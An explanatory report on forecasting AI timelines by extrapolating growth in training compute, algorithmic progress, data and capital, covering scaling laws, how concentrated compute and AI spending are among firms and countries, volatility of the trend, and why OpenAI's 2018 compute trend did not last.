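# Forecasting AI progress by extrapolating the concentration of data, compute and capital

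## How growth in data, compute and money is turned into a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated ability, given as a date or as probabilities over many dates. The ability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition means systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, and some run prediction markets, where people bet on the answer. Others extrapolate from the resources that go into AI. They measure how fast those resources are growing and continue that growth past the end of the data until the resources reach a level they think sufficient. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reported that prediction markets and resource-based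 models centred on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of researchers had a median of 2047.

### The inputs and their concentration

The resources are data, compute and money. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. It was about 5×10^26 for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI and the largest known run listed by Epoch AI. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks these quantities, and much of the field relies on its figures. Money matters only through what it buys, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves it out and names compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress. Forecasters still need to consider money because, according to Epoch AI, most of the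 growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending.

"Concentration" can mean the build-up of inputs in the largest AI projects or the share of all inputs that a few firms or countries hold. Forecasts extrapolate the build-up because ability depends on the size of the largest training runs. The share limits how long those runs can grow faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If a group of firms held a quarter of the world's compute and increased its compute fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, it would hold all of it in about three years. After that, as Epoch AI points out, growth at the top labs would depend on how fast the world makes chips.

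### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers call its average error the loss. A scaling law is an empirical rule for how the loss falls as training grows. In its simplest form:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%, whether from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. Because equal multiples of compute give equal proportional reductions, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

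Training text has to grow along with compute. The FLOP in a training run are roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned) times the amount of text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, finding that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for about ten times the text. A lab that adds too little text uses its extra compute on a model too large for its data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that following the 2020 advice wastes more compute as runs get larger, though less than a factor of ten over much of the range in use.

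### From money to a date

The calculation starts with money, which buys chips. The number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run determine training compute. The growth rates for these steps are fairly consistent with each other. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of frontier training runs (those for the most advanced models of their time) grows 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the 5x a year that Epoch measures directly for training compute.

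Forecasters next account for algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that gives the same ability for less compute. A new method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling a lab's chips. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute by the gain from better methods since some base year and call the product effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that this multiplication is sound only if a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in small and large runs.

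The weakest step in the forecast is the one from effective compute to ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats growth in compute as fairly tractable to forecast and its translation into ability as the hard part. There is evidence that the link is regular, at least on tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). Ability on that scale rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Among models built to the same recipe, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points. At that rate, six orders of magnitude of effective compute would add about 2.3 points, a little more than twice the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

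*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which used earlier generations of models to estimate the best benchmark score attainable at each level of training compute, then checked the estimate against later models. On four of six tasks, the share of later models that scored under the predicted maximum was within 2% of the expected share. In mathematics, the best score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising.

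Finally somebody has to say how much ability is enough. Some forecasters have taken the threshold from biology, by way of the computing power of the brain. Others choose a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Once the threshold is expressed in effective compute, the date is a division:

years to arrival = gap to the threshold in orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

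Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 12x a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. If the threshold lies six orders of magnitude above today's largest training run, the gap closes in 5.6 years, which is mid-2032 counting from January 2027. These numbers are assumed, but the growth rate is close to that of Genewein and colleagues, who multiply 1.5x for better hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, then round down to 10x.

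If the threshold is eight orders of magnitude away rather than six, reaching it takes 7.4 years. This hundredfold error moves the date by only 1.9 years, which explains much of the method's appeal, because nobody knows the threshold well and under fast growth that seems to matter little. Errors in the growth rate shift the date more. Without algorithmic progress, the original gap of six orders takes ten years to close.

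In the example, training compute grows 4x a year for 5.6 years, or about 2,200-fold, which requires about 47 times as much text under the equal-proportions rule. If chips improve at Epoch's measured rate, the cost of a single run rises about 240-fold, from $1 billion to $240 billion, for instance. The division used to get the date does not account for whether anyone will pay that much.

### The measured rates

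Estimates of growth in training compute roughly agree. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, and 4.4x a year for AI models since 2010. Part of this growth comes from longer training runs. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, but Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, the length beyond which they stop making economic sense. If nothing replaced that contribution, growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

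Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8x to 6.3x. A study led by Anson Ho puts the rate at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. Ho also wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where his best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The highest of these estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The table applies each rate to the same gap of six orders of magnitude.

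| Basis | Training compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Years to close six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 4x | 3x | 12x | 5.6 |
| Low end of Ho's interval for Epoch AI | 5x | 2x | 10x | 6.0 |
| 2024 estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 5x | 2.7x | 13x | 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 5x | 6x | 30x | 4.1 |
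| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 5x | 10x | 50x | 3.5 |
| MIRI | 5x | 60x | 300x | 2.4 |

One reason for the spread is that nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Ho and colleagues measured how much compute alone raised ability within three families of Meta's Llama models, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimates of algorithmic progress from the three families were 4x, 5x and 20x a year. If a forecaster takes both the threshold and the algorithmic rate from the same family, errors in the measured effect of compute partly offset, because a weaker effect both widens the gap to the threshold and increases the yearly gain from algorithms. This protection is lost when the threshold comes from one study and the rate from another.

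MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. The date for an ability that no model has yet depends on how much improved methods help the largest training runs, which may be far less. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by as much as 8,000x over the period it covers. At the frontier, compute grew by nearly 5,000x, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed only 7.5x. If those numbers are right, the dates in the bottom rows of the table are much too early. But the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have led progress at the frontier since late 2024.

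Gundlach and colleagues argue that the two growth rates in the formula may not be independent. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest of the gain they could reconstruct came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which today's language models use, and from correcting the balance between parameters and text. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, a lab that stops adding compute would also make much less algorithmic progress, and any slowdown in compute growth would cause a longer delay than the formula implies. Ho finds the argument plausible but unproven, because the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion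 concerns runs of 10^23. Writing in early 2026, he also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily.

### What "reliable" could mean

People who call a forecast of this kind reliable may mean that the inputs grew as predicted, that the ability arrived on the predicted date, or that the stated uncertainty was well calibrated, so that events given an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time.

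A forecast can easily be right about its inputs, its date or its uncertainty and wrong about the others. If compute and algorithms grow exactly as in the example but the threshold turns out to be eight orders of magnitude away, the input forecasts are perfect and the date is wrong by 1.9 years, yet a forecast of "between four and eight years" would have been right about the uncertainty. If compute instead grows only 2x a year while algorithms improve 6x, the product is still 12x and the date is right, although both input forecasts were wrong.

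Forecasts of compute and spending can be checked against new figures every quarter, but nobody has a track record of dating AGI, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2015 analysis of 95 earlier AI predictions, in which experts did no better than laymen or than past forecasts that had already failed. Their own review, whose text was mostly drafted by language models and checked by humans, rates trends in compute and capital as highly robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. By "robust" they mean consistent and independent, which is a weaker standard than accuracy. Forecasts of intermediate abilities can be tested to some extent. Ho and colleagues drew the trend line that a forecaster would have had in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as the hardest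 case for their method, so the small error is a fairly good result, but the test covers only twelve months and most timelines are much longer.

Older forecasts and market downturns allow tests over longer periods. The pace of compute growth that OpenAI described in 2018 did not last. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast had a median around 2050, but compute and algorithms have since exceeded its assumptions. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues gave a range of 2026 to 2032 for when language models would use up the public stock of good human text. Epoch AI's study estimated how much growth supply would permit through 2030, and its estimates can now be compared with supply in 2026. Telecom companies went through a boom and bust between 1996 and 2002, in which funding ran out. AI stocks and bonds fell in autumn 2026, which put the first link of the chain in doubt. A model of slower compute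 growth estimates how many years the predicted dates would slip.

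## Who holds the data, compute and capital, and whether that steadies the trend

How long the largest training runs can keep growing faster than the rest of the industry depends on how much of the data, compute and capital the biggest companies already hold. Their share of compute is the best documented.

### Compute

A handful of American companies own most of the world's AI compute. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, a chip Nvidia began selling in 2022. Epoch AI attributes 71% of that computing power to the five hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their share was 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about 25% at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs, chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

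OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab share their parent companies' chips with advertising systems and, in Google's case, with cloud customers. Chip ownership therefore doesn't show how much compute each lab uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each lab uses for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The last column of the table divides those estimates by 16 million H100-equivalents, which is the amount in operation at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), assuming installation takes one quarter.

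| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five labs together used about 38% of the world's compute. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the labs' share of those was about half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, openly released models, recommendation systems and fields such as biology and robotics.

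Compute is also concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a similar split of about 75% and 15% in March 2025, although their data covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute, but this excludes smuggled chips and compute that they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the compute in China. Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

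### Suppliers

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and chips from Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Nvidia's lead could change, as Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of compute in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. Its top four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's summary of the company's disclosures.

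A lab that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still relies on the same factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sell or use. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest layers of those chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it working, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of it. Competition between chip designers therefore does little to protect the total supply, which is one reason Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030 treated chip manufacturing as a possible limit.

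### Capital

Capital expenditure (capex) is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The Swiss bank UBS estimates that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80% of AI capex, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. The five companies that own 71% of compute are the same, except that they include Oracle instead of SpaceX. Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them, account for about 8% of AI capex. UBS expects total AI capex of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028.

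The revenue that is supposed to repay this spending comes largely from two labs. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, and cite an estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI market in June. The two labs' share is probably somewhat over half, but it cannot be calculated exactly from these figures because the dates differ and because Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI books only its cut. In the latest figures You and Bye found, no other company that only develops models had reached $1 billion a year in revenue.

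### Data

Data is harder to divide into shares, because any number of labs can copy the same web page. A lab can hold exclusive access, though, and more access now has a price. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit, a discussion site, a reported $60 million a year for the right to train on its posts. OpenAI signed a deal with the publisher News Corp that *The Wall Street Journal*, a News Corp paper, valued at more than $250 million over five years. These sums are small for the largest labs. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, more than 250 times Reddit's annual fee from Google. A university or a start-up could not pay many such fees.

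Many site owners now block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Longpre and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that within a year site owners had put off limits at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best maintained sources. Most blocks are requests that a crawler can ignore. Where crawlers obey, the blocks favour labs that already have copies of the pages.

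The most exclusive data comes from a lab's own users. OpenAI has around one billion users, and competitors cannot get their questions, corrections and accepted answers. A lab with more customers collects more of this data, so the data is probably concentrated in the same labs as revenue. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much it improves a model. Forecasts that training text would run out mostly concern public text rather than user data.

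### Why a rising share runs out

The concentration of compute matters for a timeline because it is one of three factors that set the size of the largest training run:

compute of the largest run = total stock × the leader's share × the part given to one run

Here the total stock is the number of FLOP that all the world's AI chips could perform in a year. The leader's share is the fraction available to the lab that trains the largest model, and the last factor is the fraction of that lab's yearly compute that goes into training that model. The stock can grow as long as factories make more and better chips, but the other two factors cannot exceed 100%.

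The largest training runs still use a small share of the world's AI compute. At the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume, the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 were roughly 0.5% of what the world's AI chips at the end of 2024 could have done in a year. If the largest runs grow 4x a year and the stock of AI chips grows 2.5x, this share grows 1.6x a year. If it has already reached 2%, it would reach 100% in 8.3 years (ln 50 ÷ ln 1.6), at which point one lab would be using every AI chip in the world to train one model.

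The limit comes sooner in practice, because labs also need compute for inference and experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a lab had 40% of the world's compute and gave a quarter of it to one run, that run's share of the total would stop at 10%. Growing 1.6x a year from 2%, the share would reach 10% in 3.4 years. After that, the largest run would grow only as fast as the world's stock of compute, at 2.5x a year instead of 4x, even if chip production and investment continued as before. A forecaster who looked only at past training runs would not see this slowdown coming.

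In Pilz and colleagues' data, the share of AI supercomputer capacity owned by companies rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. That share cannot double again, so company-owned capacity can no longer grow much faster than total capacity.

Leading labs will probably reach the limit on their share of the world's compute before they reach the limit on the fraction of their own compute they can give to one training run. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. The performance required grew 3.4x a year and the performance of the supercomputers grew 3.0x, a difference that could be due to chance. At those rates the tenfold margin would last about 18 years. By contrast, a group of labs that already holds a quarter of the world's compute could take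 the rest in about three years.

### Capacity growth and training growth

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, counted in 8-bit operations, a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic. The estimate is based on chip sales, so it is best read as growth across the industry rather than at any one lab. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after about 6x in 2023. The 2.6x and 2.5x rates are close because total capacity and the yearly additions to it grow at the same rate when growth is steady. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

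Frontier training compute has grown much faster, at 5x a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 2.6 leaves a gap of 1.9x a year. Longer training runs account for about 1.4x of that gap, and the largest runs would have to use a growing share of the world's chips to account for the other 1.4x. If the combined share grew 1.9x a year, it would rise from 2% to 100% in six years rather than 8.3.

That comparison probably overstates the current gap. The 5x is an average over several years, including 2023, when capacity was growing much faster than it is now. Labs have also disclosed little about their training compute since early 2025. Company-wide figures also point to a gap, but a smaller one. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

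According to Epoch AI, once the leading labs can no longer gain a larger share of compute, capex would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing 4x a year, even allowing for better chips. UBS expects capex to grow 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, those budgets would buy about 2.1x as much new compute in 2027 as in 2026, and 1.6x as much in 2028 as in 2027. Progress would continue, since even flat spending adds to the stock of compute for years, but a forecast that assumes growth of 4x or 5x a year would predict advances too early.

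### Whether a few large firms make growth steadier

So far the growth rates have been smooth. In practice companies change their plans, and it matters whether those changes cancel out. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), the economist Xavier Gabaix showed that the good and bad luck of individual firms does not average out across an economy when a few firms are very large. Economists had often assumed that it did because there are so many firms. Gabaix estimated that shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

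The growth of a total is the sum of each firm's growth multiplied by its share. If the shocks to firms are independent and equally large, the variances add up, each weighted by the square of the firm's share. Taking the square root gives:

aggregate volatility = firm volatility × √(sum of squared shares)

Suppose each firm's AI spending typically departs from its expected path by 20%. To find how much the total moves, multiply that 20% by the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares. With a hundred equal firms, the square root is 0.1 and the total moves by 2%. If five firms instead hold UBS's 80%, at 16% each, and the rest are tiny, the square root is 0.36 and the total moves by about 7%. Shares of compute ownership give almost the same result. If Google has 25% and four other hyperscalers split another 46% evenly, the total moves by 6.8%.

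In this example, concentration therefore makes the total more than three times as volatile, but this has little effect on a timeline. When capacity grows 2.6x a year, a 7% shortfall sets capacity back by about four weeks.

A timeline also depends on the largest training run, which one lab carries out, rather than on total compute. If that lab runs into trouble, another can take its place. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google DeepMind used 9% less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and at 4x growth a year it would close that gap in less than a month. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that DeepMind may already have been ahead. Having a few labs of similar size therefore protects the trend fairly well against the failure of one, but that protection would disappear if a single lab came to hold most of the world's compute.

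### Profits and common shocks

Large firms such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can keep building when outside investors hold back, because they have large profits from businesses such as advertising, retail and software. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes as likely to be highly lucrative. They would still have a use for many of their chips if demand for chatbots fell. Neoclouds have less protection, since they must keep customers and refinance their debts, but they account for only 8% of spending. UBS therefore considers delays to some projects, repricing and mergers more likely than a broad collapse.

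Capital investment already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow because they spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Meta expected to put well over half of its 2026 revenue into capital investment, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*. Profits from older businesses may be enough to keep spending near its present level, but the extrapolation depends on growth, and those profits cannot double spending year after year.

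Gabaix's calculation also leaves out events that hit all the firms at once. If the shocks to any two firms have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

aggregate volatility = firm volatility × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) × sum of squared shares)

With the same 20% for each firm, it gives:

| Correlation between firms | Five firms at 16% each, the rest tiny | A hundred equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 2.0% |
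| 0.2 | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between firms, spreading the spending over a hundred of them would hardly steady the trend. Its steadiness then depends on how strongly the firms' fortunes are correlated and how long a shock lasts. At 2.6x annual growth, a one-time 15% shortfall in capacity delays the trend by only two months, but a lower growth rate adds to the delay every year.

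The correlation is probably high. An earthquake or blockade that closed TSMC's factories would cut off supply to nearly every buyer of advanced AI chips. The big spenders also share customers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and by the third quarter Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Much of that money goes to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. If the two labs' revenue stalled, most of the companies on UBS's list would lose income at the same time.

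Investors also treat the companies as tied together. In summer 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was preparing to rent out computing capacity, which suggested that it had built too much. Hindustan Times reported that over two days an index of semiconductor shares fell 11%, SK Hynix fell 17% and Micron fell 15%. Caterpillar, which sells generators for data centres, fell 10%. These falls were in share prices rather than budgets, and Meta later raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan. The fall in AI stocks and bonds in autumn 2026 also affected many companies at once.

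UBS lists developments that would make it reconsider its forecasts, and most would affect all the large spenders at once: slower growth in the labs' revenue, weaker use of cloud capacity, tighter financial conditions, or larger investments that fail to produce better models. UBS also lists a jump in algorithmic efficiency that sharply reduces the need for compute. In the formula for a timeline, such a jump would bring the date closer even as spending fell.

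## OpenAI's 2018 compute trend and why it did not last

In May 2018 OpenAI measured the growth of compute in the largest training runs and found more than twice the yearly growth that forecasters assume today. By 2020 the largest runs had fallen well behind that trend. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and the forecast that OpenAI's trend would continue is one of the few that have had time to resolve.

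### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. The first was AlexNet, an image classifier that made deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) popular. The last were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. For most systems, it counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the number of passes through the training data. For the rest, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figure.

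AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days and used about 5×10^17 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much. On the best-fitting line through the 15 training runs, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over the same period.

OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, and that past growth could not be used to predict how long it would last. But the largest training runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought the trend could continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to feel sure it would stop soon. Its co-founder Greg Brockman spoke more confidently, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the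 trend to continue for the next five years on proven hardware.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to its analysis and found that training compute had doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Booms and busts in AI funding had apparently made little difference to this growth. This is only weak evidence that the trend could survive a bust today, because compute in those decades grew about as fast as chips improved and so, unlike today, did not need ever larger budgets.

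### Early replies about cost

Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could keep up with the trend. He used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which makes compute grow about tenfold a year. The price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.7 to 4.6 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six. Carey made a small error in combining the two rates, and the correct dates are up to half a year earlier. Even if specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper, the trend could continue for only three or four more years.

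Carey also used the trend to estimate when training runs would reach a possible threshold for AGI, the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. A middle estimate of that threshold is about 6×10^26 FLOP. On the 2018 trend, training runs would reach it within 3.5 years, around the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in July 2025. Carey did not claim that AGI would arrive at this threshold, but anyone who used it to forecast AGI would have been at least three and a half years early on the compute alone.

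Ben Garfinkel questioned the inference from more compute to more capable AI in another reply, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He warned against treating OpenAI's data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. One of his comparisons was drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially while the rate of discovery has stayed steady.

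Lohn and Musser (2022), in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that shares OpenAI's title, *AI and Compute*, estimated what training runs on the trend line would cost at Google's cloud prices. A run at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. By May 2023 the cost would have passed $13.25 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would have passed the GDP of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027, because the trend multiplies compute by more than 130 every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

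Chip supply set a similar limit. CSET's *AI and Compute* estimates that about 35 million AI chips were reaching data centres each year. By December 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed the limit by one year.

Growth slowed rather than stopped, as predicted. The prediction that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute was less accurate. CSET's follow-up, *Summary of Scaling AI*, even suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. But the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025.

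### The slower trend

GPT-3 was the first clear sign that the trend was not holding. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimated that it used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute would have grown several hundredfold between the two systems.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems, eight times as many as OpenAI's analysis. Its data show nearly the same growth rate for the period OpenAI studied. Growth over the whole decade to 2022 was much slower, and slowest among the very large projects that companies began in late 2015. The table compares these results with two later estimates, one from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank.

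| Estimate | Runs covered | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4 | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 systems, 2012–2017 | 3.7 | 9.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 systems, 2012–2022 | 5.7 | 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3x |
| CNAS | Largest models, as of 2024 | 7 | 3.3x |
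| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 | 5x |

By July 2025, the 2018 trend line was about a thousand times too high. Lohn and Musser's version reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, or about 9×10^25 FLOP, at the end of 2021. Extending it another 42 months at the same rate gives 5×10^29 FLOP, while Grok 4 used about 5×10^26. Some labs may have trained larger models without saying so, but it is very unlikely that any were a thousand times larger. The error is smaller when measured in time, because the line passed Grok 4's level in September 2022, less than three years earlier.

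Exponential growth did continue at the slower rate, and data from a longer period could have revealed that rate. For systems from 2010 to 2016, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months, or 4.8x a year. A forecaster who started from the trend line's level in October 2017 and applied that rate would have predicted about 6×10^26 FLOP for July 2025, very close to the figure for Grok 4. Some of this accuracy is luck, since the 95% interval for the growth rate runs from 2.7x to 8.4x a year, which gives forecasts from 6×10^24 to 4×10^28 FLOP.

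### Why the first estimate was so high

OpenAI's trend covered only a little over five years. For the same period, Sevilla and colleagues report a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months per doubling, or 19.5x down to 3.8x a year, so the data did not rule out the slower growth that followed. Telecom companies made a similar mistake in the 1990s when they expected a short burst of growth in internet traffic to continue for years.

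With so few runs, the extreme ones also strongly affected the slope of the trend line. AlphaGo Zero used about 55 times as much compute as Lohn and Musser's version of the line gives for its date. It made OpenAI's line steeper because it came near the end of the period, but it flattens a line that starts in 2016 because it comes near the beginning. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for record-setting runs grew noticeably more slowly after 2015 when they included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master.

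Much of the rise also came from a change that labs could make only once. In 2012 few researchers knew how to train on many chips at the same time, and a few years later they did. OpenAI's own calculations allow a comparison between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, a later experiment that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design. The later experiment used about 5,400 times as much compute:

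5,400 ≈ 400 (more chips) × 5.1 (longer run) × 2.7 (faster chips)

Measured in orders of magnitude, 70% of the increase in compute came from using 800 chips instead of 2. Another 400-fold increase would have required building facilities for 320,000 chips rather than developing a new technique.

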